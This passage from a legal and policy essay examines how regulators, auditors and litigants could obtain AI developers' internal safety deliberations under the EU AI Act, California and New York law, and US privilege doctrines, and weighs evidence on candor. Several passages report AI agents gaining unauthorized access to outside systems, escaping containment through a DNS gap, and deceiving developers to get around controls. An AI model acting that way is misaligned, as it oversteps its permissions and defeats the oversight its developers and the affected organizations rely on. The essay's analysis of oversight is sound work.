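The law also bars the FTC from releasing the documents to people who request them under FOIA. The FTC can still use them in court and share them with Congress and other law enforcement agencies, including state ones, so the restriction offers little protection to a developer mainly worried about a lawsuit by California.

### What the EU can request

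Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office, which gained enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. On August 24, the office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of the most capable models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

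Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request the documentation that developers must already keep, along with "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" (Springlex, 2024). The additional information could include safety memos. In each request, the Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants and set a deadline (European Commission, *Article 91*).

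In practice, a "necessary" standard may be no stricter than a "relevant" one. EU competition law has long let the Commission demand "necessary" information from companies, and in 1994 the EU's highest court held that this includes whatever the Commission can reasonably connect to the infringement it suspects. The duty to state a purpose has had more effect. In 2016 the same court annulled a demand to the cement maker HeidelbergCement because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely. If judges read the AI Act in the same way, OpenAI could make the Commission explain what it was looking for, but not prove that it could not get the information elsewhere.

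Another competition case produced a sorting procedure rather like Judge Sirica's, except that the investigators did the sorting instead of a judge. The Commission had demanded internal Facebook documents containing certain search terms, and Facebook objected that the search would turn up employees' medical details and other private matters. In 2020 the president of the EU's General Court required a virtual data room for the sensitive documents, where a few officials would examine them with Facebook's lawyers present before deciding which ones to add to the Commission's file.

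### Testing the model

Article 92 also lets the Commission examine a model directly when the information from developers isn't enough to assess compliance, or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and can request access to source code, but it must give reasons for the request, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page.

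The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedures. It took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can request every level of access to a model that the developer's own employees have, including access to its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. It can also make the developer turn off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did.

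This access is generous, but it covers only the model and the systems that run it. To find out why a training run continued after an alarm, the Commission would have to request the developer's staff messages under Article 91.

The EU's scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises the AI Office, must show something close to *Nixon*'s need when it asks the Commission to obtain information from a developer on its behalf. At least a third of the panel must authorize the request, and the member in charge must show that a refusal would prevent the work, according to Springlex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office*. The EU's rule makers applied this need test to the panel but left the Commission with a looser standard.

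### Whose deliberations the EU protects

Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, to request only what is strictly necessary, and to delete data they no longer need. The experts the Commission appoints have similar duties. These rules restrict what officials can do with a memo, but they don't give the developer a right to withhold it.

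The 2026 regulation contains no privilege for a developer's deliberations, but it protects the Commission's. Once the Commission has sent a developer its preliminary findings, the developer can ask to see the evidence in the file, but it has no right to see the internal documents of the Commission, the scientific panel or national authorities. The EEOC had much the same advantage over the universities it investigated.

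Under the regulation, the Commission does weigh need against harm in one situation, when the accused company wants to read documents that someone else supplied, such as a rival or an outside evaluator. Normally the company's outside lawyers and technical experts can read everything but can't show it to their client. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from them if the likely harm to the supplier outweighs the document's importance to the defense. This is similar to the balancing under *Nixon*, but the Commission does it only after it has read the document.

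EU law gives legal advice some protection, but less than US law does. In competition investigations, EU courts protect a company's communications with independent lawyers qualified in Europe, but not with its in-house lawyers. If the same rule applies to AI investigations, EU regulators could inspect an email to OpenAI's general counsel even if it is privileged in the United States.

JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, a law firm's note for AI companies, recommended clearly identifying correspondence with legal advisers. It also warned that each stage of a model's development may leave several drafts that investigators could want. Destroying those drafts would be risky. In a case about industrial bags, the European Commission raised a company's fine by 10 percent because an employee had destroyed a document, even though the company later produced a copy.

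### The code of practice

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories must give the AI Office a framework for managing severe risks, and then a report on each model before releasing it. The report must justify the developer's conclusion that the risks are acceptable and state the conditions that would invalidate this justification.

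It must also describe how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outside advice informed the decision. None of the other rules comes as close to requiring an account of deliberations. But the company writes this account itself after making the decision, and could leave out that its safety group had recommended waiting.

The code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test these models. Developers can skip this if a model is similar enough to one already known to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The code gives evaluators no general right to read the company's internal debates.

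### The first European cases

The Commission may soon find out how far its powers extend. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that Claude had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

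Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the office's first requests in October. The office asked about external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether developers run models in environments that the models can't break out of.

On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would confirm only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

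Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. The dispute affects access to deliberations because much of the argument about a model takes place before its release. If the exemption covers that whole period, the Commission will struggle to explain why it needs messages about a training run to assess compliance. The code supports applying the Act before release, since its signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's development, but a voluntary promise can't extend the Act's legal scope.

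### California and New York

SB 53, California's main law on frontier AI, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which was amended to resemble SB 53 closely, takes effect a year later. Both laws place most of their duties on companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
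| Main public document | A framework for managing catastrophic risk | A similar framework |
| Who receives incident reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline for those reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |

Under SB 53, the framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, decides whether its safeguards are good enough, uses outside assessors and governs itself. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from its own use of its models, normally every three months.

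All of these documents contain conclusions or describe procedures. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a company to hand over the memos, minutes or drafts behind them.

Incident reports also contain fairly little detail. In California, the developer must give the date, explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and describe it in a short, plain statement. It has only 24 hours to report if people are in imminent danger. Most qualifying events involve death, injury or a catastrophe, but the definition also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

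OpenAI's leak on September 20 might not qualify, since it apparently injured nobody and the agent's use of the DNS gap wasn't obviously deceptive. If it did qualify, the company could probably satisfy the law with a few sentences that left out what its staff had said to each other.

A developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe the nature of the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years, which at least preserves it for a later investigation.

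SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a case under that ban could involve a developer's internal deliberations. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that relies on this exception makes its beliefs an issue in the case, and its staff's messages may be the best evidence of those beliefs. A privilege for the messages would let the developer claim good faith while withholding any messages that contradict the claim.

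California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 and already has a general power to subpoena businesses. The California Supreme Court adopted the *Morton Salt* standard for such subpoenas in 1961, so the Attorney General doesn't have to show a special need to see internal deliberations. New York's Attorney General also has broad subpoena powers.

Neither law requires an outside audit. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

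Regulators can also get information from employees. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report serious dangers to the Attorney General, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. A memo may currently reach a regulator fastest through a worried engineer, but the regulator then sees only what the engineer chose to report.

### What Musk's lawyers obtained

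People who sue a company can sometimes obtain records that no safety law requires it to disclose. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024 over its move away from its original nonprofit structure. Discovery in a federal lawsuit covers nonprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case.

In October 2025 Musk's lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, under oath. He confirmed that in 2023 he had written the company's independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Sam Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He had sent it by disappearing email because he worried that it might leak. The lawyers read passages of the memo to him, and the transcript became public.

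Discovery also produced personal notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had written in 2017 about the company's future. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited the notes in January 2026, when she ruled that a jury should hear the case.

These papers concerned OpenAI's leadership and corporate structure more than the safety of any one model. They were about as candid as internal records get, yet they still became part of the case. A litigant could obtain safety memos the same way in a lawsuit about a safety decision.

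Several such lawsuits are under way. Stanciuc reported that eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on the day the FTC sent its demands. The states accuse OpenAI of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. If the case reaches discovery, they will presumably ask what OpenAI's staff thought about the chatbot's safety at the time.

Discovery is a poor substitute for oversight, though. It usually begins long after the decision at issue, depends on someone having grounds to sue, and covers only the issues in that lawsuit. Courts also commonly let the parties mark documents confidential, so the public may see only the passages used in court filings or at trial.

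### Two reviews under contract

Auditors can't use any of these powers, and two reviews by METR from 2025 show how much their agreements with developers can vary.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR tested whether the model could cause a catastrophe by acting on its own. OpenAI gave METR access to the model and its written reasoning. The company also answered a list of questions about the model and its training, but METR had to take the answers largely on trust. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and because it had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and noted that it had not applied to any other report on its website.

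There is a reasonable case for letting a developer check a report for trade secrets, but a right of approval goes further. Even if OpenAI changed nothing of substance, readers can't know how METR would have written the report if it hadn't needed the company's approval. Disclosing that requirement helps, because readers can at least allow for OpenAI's influence.

In October 2025 Anthropic published a long report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 model posed a very low risk of sabotage. The report came closer to showing the company's safety reasoning than test scores would have. METR read it without the public version's redactions and published a review that agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. Anthropic also released a critique by one of its internal teams.

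METR could therefore judge an argument that the public saw only in part. But it read a finished case that Anthropic had prepared for reviewers, a different kind of record from the staff's earlier messages and abandoned drafts.

Anthropic has since made this kind of review part of its policy. The version it adopted in February 2026 calls for outside experts, in certain circumstances, to read its risk reports with few or no redactions. This promise covers the reports, and Anthropic can revise the policy. OpenAI's embedded assessments may eventually give outsiders a broader view, but they too depend on terms the company accepts.

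### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want to replace these one-off arrangements with a standard scale. Their four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusions:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice, which they recommend as a baseline for frontier AI. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system.
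- **Level 2** gives auditors more nonpublic information and has them examine the company as a whole, with less reliance on its statements. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **Level 3** would test more of the assumptions that auditors now have to accept. It isn't yet feasible.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. This isn't feasible yet either.

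Auditors' access to governance records and staff interviews would depend on the scope of the audit and the level of assurance. An auditor checking one model's resistance to misuse might need very few internal memos, but one assessing whether the company's safety process works would need many more, because the memos record that process.

In *Nixon*, the prosecutor had to justify each recording separately, whereas an auditor under this scheme would justify a category of records once, when the parties agreed on the audit. That is more practical for someone who doesn't yet know what the files contain, a difficulty Judge Wald recognized when she softened the test for the grand jury in the Espy case.

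Developers might choose their own audit level, which is a weakness of this system. A company with something to hide could buy a Level 1 audit and advertise that it had passed without letting anyone see its internal debates. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and policymakers to create a body that can discipline auditors. These measures would make auditors more honest, but a company could still decline a deeper audit unless a law, customer or insurer required it.

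Under their proposal, boards and executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. The developer could correct factual errors but should not have undue influence over the conclusions. Under that rule, OpenAI could have told METR that it had misunderstood a training method but should not have had the power to reject the report.

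Brundage and colleagues suggest letting an AI system summarize or analyze information that is too sensitive to share directly. This might work for technical secrets, but it seems less promising for an argument among staff, because a summary could easily leave out the hesitant sentence that an auditor most needed to read.

### When an auditor's files become evidence

An auditor's promise of confidentiality doesn't defeat a subpoena. If an outside auditor holds a copy of a developer's safety memo, a regulator can ask the auditor for it. The FTC's investigation already includes METR, and Curi reported in October that the agency plans to send demands to other AI organizations. The developer may also lose an existing privilege by sharing the memo. Both risks give its lawyers reason to withhold the memo from auditors.

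An independent expert appointed by the European Commission to evaluate a model can rely on the Commission's legal right of access and doesn't need the developer's consent. When assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could make it harder to appoint the evaluators who know the companies best.

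The AI Office is still working out how to use outside experts. It has held a workshop on the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, and it sought advice in the Commission's *Call for participants* on evaluators who would work inside companies. But Article 92 gives an expert legal access only to the model, so only the Commission could demand the developer's memos.

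A *Nixon*-style test would therefore make American regulators prove more than relevance, and they would probably see fewer records than they do now. Auditors would gain nothing from the test alone, because they have no power to compel developers to produce records.

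## Does outside access make people less candid?

The usual reason for wanting a *Nixon*-style privilege is to protect candor. Both government privileges depend on the claim that people hold back when they expect outsiders to read their words. This is a claim about how people behave, so evidence could show that it is wrong.

It is also easy to show that people have become less candid on paper without showing that they have become less candid with their colleagues. If an engineer raises her doubts in a phone call instead of a memo, her manager still hears them. Outsiders lose a record, but the decision may be no worse. The privileges exist to prevent her from keeping her doubts to herself.

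In *Nixon*, Chief Justice Burger thought that rare disclosures would silence hardly anyone. The Supreme Court also found it "difficult to accept" that having a judge read the material in private would do much damage to confidentiality. The 1933 jury opinion that Burger borrowed from was about a much larger audience, since Justice Cardozo worried about jurors who expected their arguments to be "freely published to the world".

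In the University of Pennsylvania's case, Justice Blackmun suggested that some evaluators would respond to possible disclosure by giving better reasons for their evaluations. The U.S. Supreme Court also doubted that disclosure would make evaluators less candid because some universities already ran peer review without confidentiality, and because even the need test that the university wanted would have let some letters out. Evaluators would therefore face a risk of disclosure either way, and refusing the privilege would only increase it. Blackmun also cited an earlier case about reporters' sources, in which the justices had hesitated to create a privilege partly because nobody knew how often the threat of a subpoena deterred informants.

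Three years after that ruling, an accident at the US central bank let economists measure something similar.

### The transcripts nobody knew about

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks. All of them speak at its meetings, but only 12 vote at a time. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed that the staff then erased the tapes, but the staff first typed up a nearly verbatim transcript and kept a copy.

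Most members learned this in October 1993, while a congressman was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts and later extended the policy to new ones, each with a five-year delay. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, had told Congress that publishing half-formed ideas would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

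Researchers could now compare what the same people said before and after they learned the public would read it. Votes are a poor measure of candor here because members who disagreed with Greenspan often voted with him anyway. Meade (2005) instead looked for spoken disagreement in the transcripts from 1989 to 1997. On interest rates, voting members disagreed 11.8 percent of the time and nonvoting members 19.3 percent.

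Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether publication changed this behavior and found that members became less willing to voice dissent after 1993. Their 2004 working paper of the same name had reported the effect for opinions on both the current interest rate and the "bias", the committee's leaning about future policy.

The economy also changed after 1993, which weakens the comparison. Members may have disagreed less because they had less to disagree about.

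Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, avoided this problem by comparing newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Everyone at a meeting faces the same economy, but a newcomer has more to gain or lose from a published transcript because outsiders don't yet know how good she is. The main analysis covered the 19 people who were serving when the news came out, from four years before it to four years after, and used software to sort their words into topics.

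Hansen and colleagues also separately analyzed each meeting's discussion of the economy, which members prepare for weeks ahead, and the policy discussion that follows, in which members react to the chair's proposal and to each other. The table shows how much more a newcomer's behavior changed after 1993 than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the earlier average for all members.

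| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

The first row shows what economists call a discipline effect, in which people prepare more when they expect others to read what they said. Newcomers also brought a wider range of topics to the discussion of the economy. This is close to what Blackmun had guessed about professors. The other rows show a conformity effect, so Greenspan was partly right too. In the policy discussion, newcomers spoke up less often, asked far fewer questions, and kept to a narrower set of topics.

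To see which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured influence, meaning how well one member's choice of topics predicted what others talked about later. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including over Greenspan. They conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity. That goes a little further than the measure allows, because it can't capture objections that newcomers decided not to raise, which don't appear in the transcripts.

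The result on dissent is also fragile. The same comparison, run on Meade and Stasavage's hand-coded dissent data, found no statistically significant difference between newcomers and veterans. The fall in questions is more worrying, since a question is often the politest way to raise a doubt.

Some of the disagreement may have moved outside the meeting, where Calomiris (2020) argues that committee members now settle embarrassing disputes. Governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four of them after 1993. Publishing transcripts can't fully explain the drop, because the Fed already published its votes. Still, Greenspan used to visit governors one by one before meetings, which would have given them a chance to disagree privately. When Hansen and colleagues excluded every governor except Greenspan to check whether governors were driving their results, the effects grew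 stronger.

An AI developer's written risk assessment resembles the prepared half of an FOMC meeting, and outside readers might well improve it. The messages OpenAI's staff exchanged on September 20, while a training run continued after an alarm, are more like the policy half. If newer engineers ask half as many questions during an incident like that, the company could miss something important.

### Why companies stop writing reports

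Evidence from companies looks worse for outside access. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with 69 people who deal with cyberattacks, including lawyers, insurers and the investigators who work out how an attacker got in. After a breach, the company's lawyers often hire the investigators themselves so they can claim attorney-client privilege over the findings.

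None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because the report would have to document "all the screw ups".

When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it closely. One described his guidelines as "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable. Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If a report lists nine fixes, the client makes three, and a second attack succeeds through one of the other six gaps, a plaintiff can use the list to prove negligence.

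This caution causes problems inside the company. Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that technical staff find it harder to get money for repairs without a document to show their managers, and that spoken advice gets lost when people change jobs. Lawyers were also more willing to commission a report when the company had defended itself well, so the worst failures were the least likely to be written up.

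Burger and Blackmun both imagined a nervous individual who softens her own words. In these interviews, the investigators were mostly willing to be frank, but the lawyers stopped them. *Nixon*'s remark about jurors of ordinary firmness doesn't address this problem, because even a brave engineer can't file a report that her company has decided not to commission.

Lawyers interfered less before a breach. Most people in the study thought that companies would keep testing their defenses even though a court might later see the results, which supports Judge Hall's view in *Dowling* that businesses have their own reasons to review safety. But some lawyers also toned down these assessments. One received a report full of red warning labels and told the testers to leave it as a draft.

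The interviews can't show how common any of this is or prove what causes it. The interviewers made no recordings and didn't speak to companies' own general counsels. Many of the people they interviewed had a financial interest in the subject. Investigators are paid to write reports, and some lawyers suspected that rival firms exaggerated the importance of privilege to keep control of the work.

### Who is the reader?

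The Fed's members and the breach lawyers were worried about different readers, so the two studies can't simply be added together.

The Fed evidence is about disclosure to the public. Anyone could eventually read the transcripts, with the speakers' names attached, and judge who had been right about the economy. This evidence is the best guide to what would happen if developers had to publish their safety debates, but it probably overstates the effect of showing them to two auditors under a nondisclosure agreement.

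The breach evidence is mostly about adversaries in court. A plaintiff's lawyer looks for the most damaging sentence and uses it to seek money. OpenAI already faces such readers because several states have sued it.

Neither study isolates the effect of a confidential reviewer, the reader who matters most for audits, but the interviews offer some clues. Some lawyers said they might ask for a full report when a client faced close regulation, because the company could use the report to show the regulator that it had responded properly. Expecting an official reader can therefore lead a company to write more. Yet lawyers also often refused to give regulators anything in writing, partly because they feared that private plaintiffs might obtain it later. Courts disagree about whether a company that shows a privileged document to a regulator can still withhold it from those plaintiffs.

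That suggests much of the chilling effect would disappear if plaintiffs could not obtain documents from the reviewer. Some would remain, because a regulator can fine the company and an auditor can publish a negative assessment.

Aviation is the usual example of people being candid with an outsider in confidence. Since 1976, NASA has collected well over a million confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and others, and it removes identifying details before sharing them. This shows that people will admit errors to an outsider they trust, but we can't tell from the number of reports what each writer left out. Pilots also write their reports for NASA, whereas an auditor would read messages that engineers had written to one another.

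A study of hospitals suggests that people also hold back because of their bosses, a factor the legal argument tends to leave out. In 1996 the researcher Amy Edmondson published a comparison of drug errors in eight hospital units. Units whose nurses described a more open manager recorded more errors, apparently because people there were less afraid to report them. Eight units is a small sample, but there is similar evidence from the Fed long before 1993. Hansen and colleagues quote a former president of one regional bank, who said that a young colleague with a family to feed tended to soften his opposition to the governors, a pressure that a privilege against outsiders would not have eased.

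### What about AI developers' own staff?

None of these studies looked at AI developers, so applying them to OpenAI or Anthropic is reasoning by analogy. Two episodes involving OpenAI show how much candor might depend on who the reader is. Ilya Sutskever's fear of a leak changed how he sent his memo about Sam Altman, but apparently not what he wrote in it. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired, by contrast, thought their colleagues would keep quiet out of fear of the company.

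A developer could gather much better evidence than anecdotes. OpenAI's embedded assessments began in November 2026, so it could compare safety reviews before and after that date, much like October 1993 at the Fed. It could count the questions and objections that newer staff raised in each period and compare them with those of long-serving colleagues. It would need to check several kinds of record, including those of meetings, because a drop in written objections might only mean that people had started raising them in person.

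### When reading becomes routine

Burger's reassurance depended on disclosure being rare, so anyone who defends routine audits needs a different argument.

One possible answer comes from the Supreme Court's point about private inspection, which applies however often inspection happens. If a judge's reading does little harm to confidentiality, that is because he keeps what he reads to himself. The archivists who screened Nixon's papers could read millions of pages on the same basis. On this view, candor depends on how likely a remark is to hurt the person who made it, and frequent reading by someone who can't repeat the remark may be less threatening than rare publication.

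The Fed also provides a test of fully routine disclosure. After 1993, members assumed that every word would become public. They became more guarded but kept disagreeing, and the estimated extra shift toward agreement among newcomers was only about three percentage points. An audit would be just as routine, but far fewer people would read the deliberations.

Blackmun's point about small additions to an existing risk applies here. Staff at OpenAI already know that the FTC and several states may obtain their messages. An auditor would be one more reader, and probably not the one they fear most. The argument is weaker for a company that nobody is suing or investigating, because the auditor might be the first outsider to see any internal messages.

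### Can an uncertain privilege encourage anyone?

Another problem with a *Nixon*-style rule is that engineers must decide how frank to be months or years before a judge weighs the need for a particular document. Until then, nobody knows whether it will be disclosed.

The Supreme Court took this difficulty seriously in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), where it said that an uncertain privilege is little better than none. Upjohn, a drug maker, had learned that a foreign subsidiary had paid government officials to win business. Its general counsel sent confidential questionnaires to managers around the world, and the IRS demanded the answers. An appeals court limited attorney-client privilege to the senior people who would act on the lawyers' advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit, partly because lower-level employees often have information the lawyers need and partly because courts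 couldn't apply the limit predictably.

In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the case about a police officer's therapy, Justice Stevens rejected balancing for a similar reason. The appeals court would have let judges weigh the patient's privacy against the need for evidence, but a patient deciding whether to confide in a therapist can't know how a judge will later weigh the two.

The breach interviews give this argument some factual support. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs a security firm's report on a data breach, although the bank claimed the report was legally protected. Several lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they changed their practice because of the ruling. One said he had obtained written reports about three-quarters of the time before it, but now went without one in more than three-quarters of his cases. Privilege law still protected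 some reports, but lawyers who couldn't predict which ones preferred not to have a report written at all.

Applying the Nixon test to AI oversight could do more harm than good. Investigators would lose some evidence and spend time arguing about the rest, while developers' staff would not feel protected enough to write more freely.

Defenders of balancing can fairly reply that *Nixon* created a qualified privilege and that neither later case overruled it. The justices evidently thought that a President's advisers could tolerate some uncertainty. The effect of uncertainty also depends on the odds of disclosure. An engineer who knows that a court might order the release of one memo in a thousand may not care that she can't tell which one.

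The firmer privileges aren't completely certain either. Attorney-client privilege doesn't cover advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime, and in *Upjohn* the IRS could still question the employees about the underlying facts. In a footnote to *Jaffee*, Stevens accepted that the therapist's privilege would have to give way if only disclosure could avert a serious threat of harm. A developer whose memo describes a model that might cause a catastrophe would have trouble arguing for a stricter privilege than the therapist's.

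The most practical reply is to settle more of the questions before anyone writes a memo. An engineer has less need to predict how a judge would weigh her memo if she knows that only two named reviewers may read it, what they are looking for, and that nobody can use it against her or the company in a lawsuit. A nondisclosure agreement can provide the first two assurances, but the third would require a change in the law.

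## What else could justify protecting a company's safety deliberations?

A private company can't claim the President's privilege, and judges have mostly rejected the self-critical analysis privilege that companies proposed instead. But American law protects many private papers for reasons unrelated to the separation of powers, including lawyers' trial notes, the membership lists of political groups and hospitals' reports on their own errors. Like the President's privilege, several of these protections give way when someone proves a strong enough need. Others let an official read everything but limit how anyone can use it afterwards.

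### Notes on a sunken tug

In February 1943 the tug *J. M. Taylor* sank in the Delaware River, and five of its nine crew died. The owners hired a lawyer, Samuel Fortenbaugh, who interviewed the survivors in case the families sued. One family did, and asked for the survivors' signed statements and a written account of anything else they had told him. Fortenbaugh refused, and the trial judge held him in contempt.

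The Supreme Court sided with Fortenbaugh in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947). If opponents could read a lawyer's preparatory notes, Justice Frank Murphy wrote, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". But he allowed that an opponent might get the material if, for example, the witnesses had become hard to reach. The family's lawyer couldn't show such a need, because the survivors had already testified at a public hearing and he could interview them himself. He admitted that he wanted their oral statements partly to make sure he had missed nothing.

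Lawyers call this protection **work product**, and most of it is now in Rule 26(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. It covers material that a party or its representative prepares in anticipation of litigation. To get this material, an opponent must show a "substantial need" for it and an inability to obtain the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. A judge decides, sometimes after reading the document in private. Even if the opponent succeeds, the judge must protect the lawyers' opinions and legal theories. In *United States v. Deloitte LLP*, Chief Judge Sentelle (2010) quoted an earlier case that called these "virtually undiscoverable", which makes a trial lawyer's private thoughts harder to obtain than a President's.

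This is very close to the *Nixon* test, but it rests on the needs of the adversary system instead of the Constitution's division of powers. A company can also invoke it against regulators. In *Upjohn*, the Supreme Court applied it to a demand from the IRS, but the self-critical analysis privilege failed against the FTC.

A developer would have difficulty linking its safety deliberations to litigation. Most federal appeals courts ask whether someone prepared the document "because of" an expected lawsuit. A document that also has a business purpose can be protected, but not if the company would have written much the same thing anyway. In 2009 the First Circuit ordered the manufacturer Textron to give the IRS its estimates of the extra tax it might owe if it lost disputes over its returns. Lawyers had helped to prepare the estimates, but the company needed them for its financial statements.

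OpenAI's staff would have argued about whether Astra was too dangerous even if no one was likely to sue, so their memos probably aren't work product. A review that the company's lawyers commissioned after California sued over the escaped agents probably would be. *What's Good for the Goose* cites a 1995 article which found that companies, unable to rely on the self-critical analysis privilege, were already trying to use work product and attorney-client privilege for internal audits. The work product doctrine gives companies a reason to bring in lawyers after something has gone wrong, but does little to protect an engineer who objects beforehand.

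### When shareholders want the lawyers' advice

Another private-law test comes from *Garner v. Wolfinbarger* (1970). Shareholders in an Alabama life insurance company said it had misled them when selling them stock, and they wanted to know what its lawyer had advised about the sale. The company claimed attorney-client privilege, which normally doesn't yield to an opponent's need.

Judge John Godbold of the Fifth Circuit reasoned that managers don't run a company for themselves. They owe duties to the shareholders, so they can't always use the company's privilege to keep those same shareholders from learning what they did. He also worried about shareholders who sue merely to harass, and required them to show "good cause". His list of relevant factors included:

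- how many shareholders are asking and how much stock they own
- whether their claim is plausible, and whether it alleges a crime or something less serious
- how much they need the information, and whether they could get it elsewhere
- whether they have identified particular communications or are "blindly fishing"
- whether disclosure would reveal trade secrets

The judge can read the advice in private first, and can restrict who sees it afterwards.

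In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court adopted *Garner* in a case about Walmart. A pension fund wanted to know how executives had handled allegations that the company's Mexican subsidiary had bribed officials. The fund was partly complaining about the internal investigation, and it couldn't learn from ordinary business records how managers had conducted it. The court upheld an order to produce privileged papers. An investor asking why OpenAI's staff let a training run continue after an alarm could make a similar argument if lawyers had advised on the response.

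OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so their investors might be able to use the rule. But Delaware made it harder to get that far in 2025, when it limited most shareholder inspections to a defined set of formal records, such as board minutes. To see other specific records, a shareholder normally has to show a "compelling need" and prove that the records are essential. This test is at least as demanding as the one in *Nixon*, and it applies even to records that aren't privileged.

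A regulator can't rely on Godbold's reasoning the way a shareholder can, because it depends on the duty that managers owe to whoever is asking. Both developers are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also consider the people affected by the company's conduct, so someone could argue that those people deserve access too. That argument would probably fail in court, because Delaware lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue to enforce the directors' duty. It makes more sense to put it to legislators, who can decide that managers shouldn't keep secrets from the public about risks that the public bears.

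### Limits on what the government can demand

Companies also have their own constitutional rights. The Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, requires an agency's demand to be relevant and not too broad. It gives a safety memo no more protection than an invoice, and it doesn't restrict what officials do with the memo once they have it.

The Fourth Amendment usually guarantees a company a chance to object before it has to hand over records. Los Angeles once required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down that requirement 5–4 because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. A law that let inspectors read a developer's internal messages on the spot and punished any refusal would face the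 same objection. The main exception is for closely regulated industries, and the Court said it had recognized only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

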